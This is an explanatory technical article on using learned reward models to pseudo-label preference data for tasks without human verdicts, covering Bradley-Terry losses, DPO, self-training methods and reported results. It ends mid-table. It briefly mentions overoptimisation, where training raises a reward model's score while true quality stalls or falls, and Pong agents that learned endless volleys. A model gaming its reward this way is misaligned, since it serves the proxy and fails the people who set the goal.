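# Using Learned Reward Models to Produce Preference Data for Tasks That Lack Labelled Outcomes

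## What is a reward model, and why use one to label tasks?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a task and a candidate output and returns a single numerical score. The score predicts how favourably people, or whatever other source supplied the training labels, would judge that output. Developers of language models use these scores for several purposes, including producing training data. The reward model ranks outputs for tasks where nobody has judged the outputs, and the developers train a language model on the rankings as if a person had supplied them.

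Suppose a hospital group wants a language model to draft replies to patients' written questions. Its clinicians have marked the better draft in each of 400 pairs. The group would also like to train on another 20,000 questions it has on file, but no clinician has compared drafts for them. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs $10 to $30. At those rates, the first 400 comparisons cost at most $12,000. One comparison for each remaining question would take roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours and cost $200,000 to $600,000.

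Each of the clinicians' verdicts is a labelled outcome, as is a known answer to a maths problem or the result of a software test. Each of the 20,000 questions is an unlabelled task, meaning that the model can write drafts for it but no verdict exists. The language model being trained is the policy, and a draft sampled from it during that training is an on-policy output. A preference pair consists of a task and two outputs, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The mark is a gold label if it comes from the source that a study treats as its standard, and a pseudo-label (some papers write "silver label") if a learned model assigns it.

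A gold label need not come from a person. Lee and colleagues report that their method, with 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset, beat strong baselines that had 10% of it. The labels in UltraFeedback are a language model's ratings, so the experiment shows a reduction in model ratings rather than in human effort. It does not show whether the same ratio would hold for labels from clinicians.

### Why the labels are missing

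The most obvious reason to use a reward model is the cost of human judgment, which varies greatly with what is being judged. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid contractors to compare video clips one to two seconds long, which took them 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. Even so, they considered it too expensive to have a person supply the reward directly, because the systems they had in mind learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

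Some tasks, such as writing a clear and suitably cautious reply to a worried patient, have no automatic check. When a program can check the result, by comparing a number with the right answer or running a test on a piece of code, developers can train on that result without a reward model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the whole field of preference training to problems that are hard to specify. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. People recognise success when they see it, but it is far from obvious how to write it as a function of the robot's sensors.

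Sometimes the outcome arrives too late to use in training. For example, it may take weeks to learn whether a reply spared a patient an unnecessary trip to the emergency department. Developers can fit a reward model to old cases with known outcomes, use it to predict the outcomes of new ones, and eventually check those predictions against what happened.

The last and more troublesome reason is that people may be unable to judge reliably. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, note that people struggle to evaluate the complex behaviour of systems that outperform them. This can happen with modest systems too. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, and they suspect that short clips of the game were confusing to look at.

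Whether a reward model helps depends on which of these reasons applies. If labels are expensive, slow or impossible to automate, someone can still label a small sample well, and a reward model can use that sample to label more tasks. But if the judges are wrong, the reward model learns their mistakes and repeats them across many more tasks.

### From two scores to a probability

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the task, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two outputs, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first output:

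$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The probability is one half when the margin is zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the verdicts the judges actually reached. With $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

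$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose that partway through training, the model scores draft A at 1.2 and draft B at 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a clinician prefers A is about 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the clinician preferred A and 1.17 if the clinician preferred B. In the second case, the next update pushes B's score up relative to A's, more than twice as hard as it would have pushed A's score up relative to B's in the first case.

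Only the margin enters the formula, so adding 100 to both drafts' scores changes nothing, and the absolute level of a score has no meaning. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model has ordered both pairs correctly, yet the rejected response to the first prompt outscores the preferred response to the second by 99 points. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank drafts of the same reply, but its training does not guarantee that a draft scoring 5 on one question is better than a draft scoring 3 on another.

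### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The reward model's rankings still have to change the policy. A common tool is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the standard objective of preference training. That objective asks for a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose outputs score highly without straying too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

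$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the score gives

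$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the task, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two outputs for the same task, and Bradley-Terry needs nothing except that difference. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has made an output likelier than it was under the reference. Putting the expression for the score into the reward-model loss then yields the DPO loss:

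$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

It is the same loss as before, with the policy's own log-probability ratios in place of the scores.

If no clinician had ever compared drafts A and B, the reward model could still label them. It scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, so A becomes the preferred output and B the rejected one. When DPO begins, the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training with $\beta = 0.1$ continues until A is about 20 times as likely as it was under the reference and B about 148 times less likely, the logarithms of the ratios are about 3 and −5. The implied scores are then 0.3 and −0.5, so the margin is again 0.8, and the loss has fallen to 0.37, the same as the reward model's loss at that margin.

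However, the pseudo-label records only that A ranked above B, and drops the reward model's estimate of a 31% chance that a clinician would have picked B. DPO in its basic form therefore treats this pair just like one with a margin of 8, where the estimated chance of a reversal is about 1 in 3,000. The errors may not average out over many pairs, either. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators trained on a few human-labelled pairs and many synthetic ones, points out that a biased labelling model departs from human preference in a consistent direction. Training on its labels can then shift the policy towards the labelling model's preferences and away from people's.

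### The pipeline in five steps

For the hospital group, the whole procedure looks like this.

1. Label. Clinicians compare 400 pairs of drafts. In other settings the labels come from a program or a stronger model.
2. Fit. Developers train a reward model on most of those pairs and keep some back to see how often its ranking agrees with the clinicians'.
3. Sample. The policy writes several drafts for each of the 20,000 unlabelled questions. Four apiece would make 80,000.
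4. Rank. The reward model scores the drafts, and the developers turn the ranking for each question into a preference pair, for instance by taking the best and the worst draft.
5. Train. DPO, or a similar method, fits the policy to the 20,000 pseudo-labelled pairs, often with the original 400 mixed in.

The developers can then go back to the third step with the improved policy, so that the next batch of pairs is again on-policy.

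For the second step, they usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into one number, as Lambert describes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a fairly typical modern example. It adds a linear predictor to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters, and trains it on human preference pairs. A single pass through the data worked better than longer training. The held-out pairs matter because the raw score alone doesn't show whether it is reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy and recommends judging it by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether pairs given a 70% probability really go that way 70% of the time) and the behaviour it produces downstream.

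Humans make judgements only in the first step of this pipeline. Everything the policy learns about the clinicians' standards from the 20,000 questions comes from a reward model trained on at most 400 of their verdicts.

### Two neighbouring methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its classic form, shares the first two steps and then uses the score directly. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The size of the score drives each update, so training uses information that a pseudo-label discards. However, the method is complex, and Rafailov and colleagues point to the burden of training several models and sampling from the policy inside the training loop. Stored preference pairs are easier to handle, because developers can read them, discard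 doubtful ones or send a sample to the clinicians before training starts. But the pairs become outdated as the policy moves away from the version that wrote them. Both methods risk overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls.

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to make a separate reward model unnecessary, but in their outline, people label the sampled pairs. Where no human labels exist, a reward model labels the pairs instead.

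Developers can instead skip the first two steps by prompting an untrained judge. They give a general-purpose language model written instructions, a question and two replies, and ask which reply is better. Lambert reports that many developers now create preference data this way, but that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of predicting preferences. A prompted judge applies its instructions and its general standard for a good answer, whereas the hospital group's reward model learns patterns from the 400 verdicts. These include some that the clinicians could not have put into words and probably some that they never meant to teach, such as a preference for longer replies. Developers can also combine the two methods by training a reward model on a prompted judge's verdicts. The judge then supplies the gold labels, and the reward model imitates it at lower cost.

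### Earlier work

The idea of training a system on its own outputs is much older than language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. With a teacher, the machine converges to the optimal detector. Scudder showed that if the machine learns from its own output instead, it no longer reaches the optimum but performs almost as well in any practical case.

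The general method is now called self-training. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a loop in which one trains a classifier on the labelled set, uses it to pseudo-label the unlabelled examples on which it is most confident, trains a new classifier on both sets, and repeats. The restriction to confident examples is essential because if the classifier labelled everything in the first round, the retrained version would perform identically to the original. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) applies the same loop to reward models.

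Christiano and colleagues used a reward model to score behaviour that people had not rated. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Human raters compared short segments of the agents' trajectories (a trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions on one task). A neural network fitted to those comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula then supplied the reward for everything else the agents did. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed close to those trained on the true reward, and a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The evidence from human raters is limited, because each robotics task had only one run with human labels. The averaged curves came from runs in which a program compared segments by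 their true reward. On most tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's.

The same experiments provided early evidence of a problem with fixed labelled sets. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, using the program's labels, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they played volleys that went on indefinitely.

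*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) combined the two lines of work. Its reward model predicted the winner in pairs of behaviour clips that nobody had judged, and SURF added these pseudo-labels to the model's training data when the predicted probability exceeded 0.99 or, on some tasks, 0.999. It also cropped the clips at random to get more training examples from each label. On a simulated task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it built on, needed 2,500. All these comparisons came from a script that ranked clips by the true reward and never made a mistake, so the sixfold reduction would probably be smaller with human raters. SURF also used its pseudo-labels only to improve the reward model. The policy learned from the reward model's scores, and new comparisons were added during training.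 In the five-step pipeline, the policy trains directly on the pseudo-labelled pairs, and no new human comparisons correct them unless the developers collect more.

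## How is a reward model trained from a small labelled set?

A language model with billions of parameters can memorise 400 verdicts without learning much about what the hospital's clinicians value. To reduce this risk, the developers can choose a reward model design that has less to learn from the labels. They can also continue training the model on pairs of drafts that no clinician has compared.

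### Three designs and what each one outputs

The Bradley-Terry loss assumes a scalar scorer, a model that takes in one draft and outputs one number. Ranking four drafts requires four passes through the model, and the ranking is always consistent because numbers can't form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A pairwise comparer takes the question and two drafts together and returns the probability that the first draft is better. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, by He, Wang and colleagues, describes a simple way to build one. They put the question and both drafts into a fixed template and trained an ordinary language model to predict the letter A or B as its next token. The probability of that letter is the preference score. This design does not assume that each draft has a single underlying quality. However, the model can become biased towards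 whichever draft appears first, so they shuffled the order. The number of passes needed to compare every pair also grows quickly, from 6 for four drafts to 120 for sixteen.

A generative reward model writes a critique of the two drafts before it gives a verdict. Write $s$ for the instructions, the question and both drafts, $z$ for the critique and $w$ for the verdict. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, give the training loss as

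$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(z \mid s) - \log \pi(w \mid s, z)$$

The first term trains the model to write the critique, and the second trains it to reach the right verdict from that critique. Few preference datasets include critiques, so developers usually have to generate them. The design is also slow. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 critiques per pair and took the majority verdict, which added 1.6 points of accuracy on one dataset. *IRPM* (2026) trains a generative model to score one response at a time, to avoid the extra computation of pairwise comparisons during reinforcement learning.

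With plenty of labels, the three designs are about equally accurate on tasks like those in their training data. Mahan and colleagues trained all three from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, and each matched the labels on about 73% to 74% of held-out pairs from the same dataset. The reasoning model was more accurate than the other two only on kinds of task that were not in its training data.

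### Which design needs the fewest labels

The generative design needs the fewest labels if its underlying language model can already judge. In the same experiment, before any preference training, Llama agreed with 67.75% of the held-out labels when the prompt told it to reason first and 52.25% when it had to name the winner immediately. A new scalar head has random weights, so it starts at about 50%. Training therefore had to add about 6 points to the reasoning judge and more than 20 to the scalar scorer.

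Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, took the use of small labelled sets furthest, with only 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model proposes written criteria that would explain why the preferred response won. It then judges the pair by those criteria and revises them if it picks the wrong response. A selection step removes duplicate criteria, and the rest become a marking guide for the judge, whose weights never change. With this guide, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 78.20% for a scalar reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs.

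The paper presents this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. That is a bit misleading, because Qwen3-8B scored about 74.4% without a guide. The 70 pairs added 6.54 points, and the rest of the score came from the model's earlier training. The pairs came from two datasets, one labelled by humans and one rated by GPT-4.

Some language models are unsuitable starting points. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a generative reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct failed, but training one from a related model that had already learned to reason before responding worked. Accuracy also depends on which critiques are used in training. When Mahan and colleagues trained Llama only on its own critiques that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy stayed at 67.4%. It reached 73.9% when they used DPO to contrast those critiques with ones that had led to wrong verdicts.

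Developers who want the speed of a scalar scorer can freeze the language model and train only a small network on its internal representation of each response. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) compared this with full training on 1,000 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each test prompt, and a much more extensively trained reward model scored the picks. The small network's picks averaged 1.43 and the fully trained model's averaged 1.49. On a summarisation dataset, the small network's picks scored higher, 0.78 to 0.69.

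### Refitting on confident guesses

Self-training is the other way to get more use out of a small set of labels. He et al. call their version semi-supervised reward modelling (SSRM). They gathered about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. Some of the labels came from people, as in HH-RLHF, and others from GPT-4, as in UltraFeedback.

For Llama3-8B, He and colleagues first trained a model to compare pairs of responses, using one-sixteenth of the labels (43,750 pairs). The model then predicted which response would be preferred in each remaining pair, and this prediction became the pseudo-label. They kept a pseudo-labelled pair only if the model gave its predicted winner a probability of at least 0.8. About 51,000 pairs met this threshold in the first round. They added these to the labelled pairs and trained again, for a single pass through the data.

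Each refit started from the original Llama checkpoint rather than the previous round's model, because further passes over the same data tend to cause overfitting. Each newly fitted model then replaced the earlier pseudo-labels by labelling all the unjudged pairs again, and by the third round about 308,000 pairs passed the threshold. Gemma-2B, a smaller model, went through the same procedure with one-quarter of the labels.

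He et al. measured accuracy on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The scores below are averages over its four categories.

| Training stage | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 51.99 | 48.34 |
| Labelled subset only | 68.83 | 52.44 |
| Round 1 | 78.98 | 55.34 |
| Round 2 | 82.78 | 62.24 |
| Round 3 | 84.19 | 62.54 |
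| All labels | 86.21 | 65.76 |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between training on the labelled subset and training on the full set for Llama, and 76% for Gemma. In an appendix, He and colleagues report that Llama reaches 83.72 with one-quarter of the real labels and no self-training. Three rounds of pseudo-labels therefore helped Llama about as much as adding 131,000 real labels, which would raise the labelled share from one-sixteenth to one-quarter. This means SSRM reduced the number of real labels needed by a factor of about four, which is considerable but well short of sixteen.

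Better rankings also led to a better policy. Using Gemma before and after self-training, He and colleagues labelled the same pairs twice, then trained a separate Gemma-2B policy on each set of labels with DPO. GPT-4 graded the policies on MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale. The model scored 1.41 before DPO, 1.76 after training on the earlier labels, and 2.29 after training on the later ones.

The gains shrank with each round for Llama and almost stopped after the second for Gemma. He and colleagues think Gemma had reached the limit of its capacity, but their data counts suggest that a lack of new data also contributed. Gemma's training set grew from 310,000 pairs to 406,000 between the first and second rounds, then fell to 403,000, so the third refit had little new data. Llama's training set and score were both still increasing in the third round.

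Self-training is mostly not responsible for Gemma's poor result on Chat Hard, the category of trickier chat comparisons. Gemma's accuracy there fell from 50.00 to 35.96 during the supervised step, before there were any pseudo-labels, and training on all the real labels brought it back only to 37.50. A score of 35.96 is well below chance, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong response. He and colleagues attribute this to a conflict over length. The ordinary Chat category tends to reward longer responses and Chat Hard simpler ones, and a small model struggles to learn when each applies. Gemma's Chat score rose from 52.51 to 90.78 during the same supervised step.

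Pseudo-labels can cause the same problem, though. PairRM, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, began self-training without a supervised step. Its average score rose from 58.03 to 70.12 over three rounds, while its Chat Hard score fell from 53.29 to 42.98.

### Why keeping every guess adds nothing

It may seem wasteful to discard the pairs below 0.8, since most of those guesses are probably right as well. The gradient shows why they don't help. Let $m$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the first response, so that its probability is $\sigma(m)$, and let $q$ be the label on the pair. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is

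$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - q$$

If $q$ is the model's own probability, the slope is zero and training does not change the model. SSRM instead rounds the probability to 0 or 1. A pair at 0.55 gets the label 1, so the slope is −0.45 and training pushes the probability up. Every pair pushes the probability further in the direction it already leaned, so the model's predictions become more confident, but no pair pushes the model to reverse one. He et al. cite a standard textbook on this point and did not test it themselves.

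Filtering changes which pairs the model learns from. Suppose the hospital's reward model ranks 70% of all unjudged pairs correctly, but 90% of those where its confidence exceeds 0.8. Perhaps in most of these high-confidence pairs, one reply leaves out an urgent warning. If the better replies in those pairs also tend to give the patient a clear next step, the refitted model can learn to score replies higher for that too. It may then correct some of its wrong rankings of pairs where both replies include the warning. The improvement depends on this kind of connection between easy pairs and hard ones.

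### When a probability of 0.8 means 80%

The filter also depends on calibration. If the reward model is well calibrated, at most one in five of the pseudo-labels that pass a 0.8 threshold should be wrong. If it is overconfident, and the preferences it predicts with a probability of 0.8 are correct only 65% of the time, then over a third of the labels near the threshold are wrong, and the next round of training uses them as if clinicians had supplied them. Underconfidence is less harmful, since it only makes the developers discard some usable pairs.

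Gemma was underconfident after its supervised step, so the labels that passed the 0.8 threshold were more reliable than that number implies. After three rounds of SSRM, its probabilities were closer to the true frequencies. He and colleagues could check this because they had the hidden labels, which the hospital group would not have. The group also could not treat a rise in the number of pairs passing the threshold as evidence that the model was improving. Park and colleagues, whose SURF method used much stricter thresholds for simulated robots, note that training on pseudo-labels itself makes a model more confident about unlabelled samples.

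In the personalised method PerSPL, Xu and colleagues refit the functions that convert scores into confidence after every pass through the data. They use only labelled comparisons for this, so the reward model's own guesses never enter the calibration. They also reset the reward model to random weights before each new round, so that its weights don't carry over errors from the previous one.

But a small labelled set limits how precisely calibration can be checked. Suppose the hospital group holds out 100 of its 400 comparisons, the reward model gives a probability above 0.8 for 40 of them, and the clinicians agree with it on 32 of those 40. The observed agreement rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%.

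Some methods also use agreement between predictions as a sign of reliability. *LEASE* (2024), which learns from stored trajectories, trains several reward models and keeps a pseudo-label only if confidence is high and the models' predictions vary little. *ConsistRM* (2026) checks whether a single generative model's verdicts are consistent, and also rewards the model for critiques that agree in meaning. These checks can catch random errors but are less effective against a mistake that all the models learned from the same 400 labels.

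Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across tasks, so the threshold should apply to a comparison rather than to a raw score. Lee and colleagues nonetheless label a single response good if its score exceeds a cutoff and bad otherwise. They prove that a suitable cutoff exists if the scores of winning and losing responses are far enough apart, but Bradley-Terry training alone does not guarantee that separation.

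### Other ways to stretch the labels

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) change the rule for selecting answer pairs as training goes on. Their reward model estimates the probability that each answer is good. At first they keep a pair if one answer is above 0.55 and the other is below 0.45. Once few pairs qualify, they switch to pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad. They stop training when those run out too.

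The paper tests self-training with three language models, starting from 15% of the labels in each of four datasets. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by 7.88 points on average and ended 0.3 points below that of models trained on all the labels. For Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, where the labels are human, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.56%, compared with 70.45% using all the labels. The paper describes all its labels as human, but GPT-4 produced those in UltraFeedback. On Stack Overflow questions, Llama 3 8B trained on 15% of the labels already matched the 69% accuracy it reached with all of them, so self-training had little lost accuracy to recover.

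Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that the first model beats chance and that confident predictions are right more than half the time in every round. These assumptions seem too weak. If a model is right on 70% of pairs and its confident labels are right on only 55%, training on those labels could easily make it worse. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, Llama 2 13B lost accuracy on UltraFeedback in the second round.

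Fifteen per cent of a large dataset is also far more than most groups will have. Tao and colleagues tried the self-evolved approach with 1,000 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. Enlarging the training set eightfold with the reward model's own labels raised the score of its picks from 1.49 to 1.63. When a well-trained outside reward model supplied the labels, the score reached 1.93. On the summarisation data, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.75 with the model's own labels and to 1.23 with the outside model's.

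Their alternative, LENS, takes the language model's internal representation of each labelled response, compresses it to as few as 16 numbers, adds a little random noise, and expands the result to produce a synthetic response. Each synthetic response inherits the original's label, so LENS does not have to guess verdicts. If the noise and compression error are small, the better response should stay better, and Tao and colleagues prove a bound on how much the margin can shrink. On HH-RLHF, enlarging the dataset eightfold raised the score from 1.43 to 2.20. With only 100 labelled pairs, enlarging it fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

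These scores come from another reward model, so they don't establish that people would prefer the chosen responses. LENS also creates variations on the labelled responses without using the unlabelled tasks, so if the hospital's 400 comparisons include no questions about children's medicines, LENS won't add any.

GRAM-R² trains a reward model to give reasons as well as verdicts. A separate model first learns to explain a verdict it is given, using 40,500 pairs with written human feedback. This explainer then writes critiques for a million labelled pairs that lack them, and the reward model trains on those pairs and critiques. In each of three further rounds, the reward model judges 500,000 unlabelled pairs from Stack Exchange, and the explainer writes critiques to match the verdicts. A majority vote over several runs and a confidence threshold remove doubtful verdicts.

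GRAM-R², built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect subtle differences in quality. A generative model trained on the same labels scored 79.2% and a scalar scorer 76.0%. It is hard to say how much of GRAM-R²'s advantage came from the unlabelled data. Wang, Mu and colleagues found that gains were largest up to 1.5 million examples, including the million labelled pairs, and smaller over the next million unlabelled pairs.

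The explainer generates a critique to support whichever verdict it receives, so if a wrong pseudo-label gets past the filters, the reward model trains on a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models without preference labels. They split passages of mathematical web text in two, then treated the true continuation of each opening as the preferred output and continuations from other passages in the same batch as rejected outputs. Training on 11 million tokens of this text improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points.

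The gain depended heavily on where the passages could be cut. It was 0.8 points when they could break only at the ends of sentences. Allowing breaks anywhere left more neighbouring chunks of the same document in a batch, which made the wrong continuations harder to tell from the right one. Fan and colleagues also added a penalty that keeps scores close to zero, because labels this noisy can otherwise produce huge, overconfident margins.

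The final scores were modest, from 33.2% to 57.0% depending on the language model. Most items in RewardBench 2 involve choosing the best of four responses, so guessing would score about 25%. A reward model trained on web text seems to learn which continuation fits, which overlaps only partly with what people prefer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) extends the idea to images, although it uses one labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the language model to read.

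*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) introduces SAVE, a method that uses the policy's own outputs to improve an already strong reward model. An extra component predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a given prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above that average as good and those below it as bad, and trains the reward model to separate the two groups further. It skips responses close to the average early in training and includes them later.

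Self-training raised average accuracy across six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% with no new labels. Simpler alternatives did worse. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, the idea behind a 2024 method called West-of-N, gave 76.1%. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain that this pairing forces the scores apart even when both responses are correct. Replacing the learned average with the plain mean of the sampled scores lowered accuracy to 68.6%, so self-training can evidently make a good reward model much worse if the rule for making labels is slightly wrong.

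| Method | Labels used | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| SSRM, Llama3-8B | 43,750 pairs, from people and models | 68.83 to 84.19 on RewardBench |
| Self-Evolved Reward Learning | 15% of each dataset, from people or GPT-4 in the sets named above | 7.88 points on held-out pairs, on average |
| LENS | 1,000 human-labelled pairs | 1.43 to 2.20, as scored by another reward model |
| GRAM-R², 8B | About 1.04 million pairs, 40,500 with human explanations | 85.7 on RM-Bench, against 79.2 for a generative model with the same labels |
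| Web text | No preference labels | Up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2 |
| SAVE | None beyond those behind its starting model | 76.0 to 77.3 across six benchmarks |

The gains in the table cannot be compared directly because the tests and starting points differ so much. The largest gains came from reward models that were weak to begin with. SSRM added 15 points to a model that started at 69%, while SAVE added about one point to a model already trained on a large labelled set.

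### What newer benchmarks show

The 2024 RewardBench scores are now mostly of historical interest. The 3-billion-parameter model that SAVE starts from scores 93.0% on RewardBench, nearly 7 points more than Llama3-8B scored with all of SSRM's labels. The same model scores 74.7% on RewardBench 2, 69.2% on JudgeBench, which tests judgments of complex responses, and 68.4% on another benchmark of human preferences. A reward model can therefore score above 90% on the old test and still get about three in ten comparisons wrong on a newer one. He et al. tested their reward models only on the original RewardBench, so it is unclear how much of SSRM's improvement would appear on the harder tests.

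Untrained judges have improved as well. In 2024, He and colleagues asked Llama3-8B to answer with a letter, without any preference training, and its accuracy was close to chance. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, scores about 74% on RewardBench 2 as an untrained judge, roughly level with SAVE's specialised starting model. Before fitting anything, the hospital group should therefore use its 400 comparisons to measure how often an untrained judge already agrees with its clinicians, and whether a marking guide drawn from some of their verdicts raises agreement on the rest. Self-training is worthwhile only if it beats that result on clinician comparisons held out from training.

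## How do scores become a preference dataset?

Suppose the policy writes six drafts, A to F, of a reply to one patient's question, and the hospital group's reward model scores them 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.8, −0.3 and −1.2. For each of the 15 possible pairs, the developers can use the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the probability that a clinician would prefer the higher-scoring draft. The probability is 0.96 for A and F, whose scores differ by 3.3, but only 0.52 for C and D, whose scores differ by 0.1. The developers have to decide which pairs to train on and whether a pair like C and D should count as much as A and F.

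### Which pairs each rule keeps

The last column below gives the share of labels that a clinician would reverse, assuming that the reward model is well calibrated.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Expected share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | All 15 | 22% |
| Best against all | AB, AC, AD, AE, AF | 18% |
| Best against random | One of those five | 18% |
| Probability of at least 0.8 | AE, AF, BE, BF, CF, DF | 10% |
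| Best against worst | AF | 4% |

Training on all pairs uses every comparison, but most of them involve middling drafts. Draft D is the rejected output in three pairs and the preferred one in two, so training pushes the policy both away from it and toward it. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that with $K$ outputs, only a fraction $2/K$ of the pairs include the best one. That is a third of the pairs here and an eighth with 16 drafts. The paper's method therefore starts by pairing the best output with each of the others.

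A probability threshold gives cleaner labels but changes the mix of questions in the dataset. Draft F appears in four of the six surviving pairs. A question with one terrible draft can supply many pairs, while a question whose drafts all score within about 1.4 of each other supplies none. Pairing only the best draft with the worst gives exactly one pair per question and the fewest errors, but it discards the reward model's scores for B, C, D and E.

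### West-of-N

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) builds a full procedure around the best-against-worst rule. Its name combines "best of N" and "worst of N".

1. Train a base preference model on the labelled pairs.
2. For each unlabelled task, sample N outputs from the policy. Pace and colleagues used 64.
3. Find the best and the worst by their scores or, if the base model is a pairwise comparer, by a tournament. The tournament starts with 32 random pairs, then winners meet winners and losers meet losers until one overall winner and one overall loser remain.
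4. Make those two outputs a preference pair.
5. Optionally, filter the pairs. One filter keeps pairs on which the base model is most confident. Another keeps pairs that the policy is fairly likely to write, as measured by $\log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$. Performance on validation data decides where each cutoff goes.
6. Train a new scalar reward model on equal numbers of original and new pairs.

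The tournament takes 94 comparisons for 64 outputs, while comparing every possible pair would take 2,016. The last step produces a reward model, but developers can also use the same pairs directly in DPO.

To find out which part of the procedure matters, Pace and colleagues compared several pairing rules on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset with about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. They trained the base model on half of the human labels and built the pseudo-labelled pairs from posts in the other half. In the table, accuracy is agreement with held-out human labels. The win rate is how often the summary that the reward model scores highest out of 64 beats a single summary from the policy, as judged by a smaller model trained on separate human comparisons.

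| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Win rate of its picks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9 | 85.2 |
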